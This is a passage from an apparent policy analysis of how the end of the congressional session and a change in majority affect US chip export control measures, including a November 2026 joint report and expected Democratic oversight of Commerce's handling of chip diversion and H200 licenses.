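The Select Committee could lose its subpoena power or disappear, depending on whether the new majority renews it. Bills that have not passed by early January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The defense act is therefore the last realistic chance to pass the chip measures in the current Congress. The joint report of November 2026 came out only about six weeks before that deadline, so most of its 12 recommendations will depend on Democrats, who did not join in releasing it.

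Democrats may be willing to support stricter chip controls. On the day Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Senators Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Democrats as pressing the president over his dealings with Xi. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's handling of chip diversion. With control of the committees, Democrats can demand Commerce's records on Megaspeed and the H200 licenses. Such an inquiry would examine American decisions as much as Chinese abilities, and Congress can subpoena Commerce's files far more easily than DeepSeek's.
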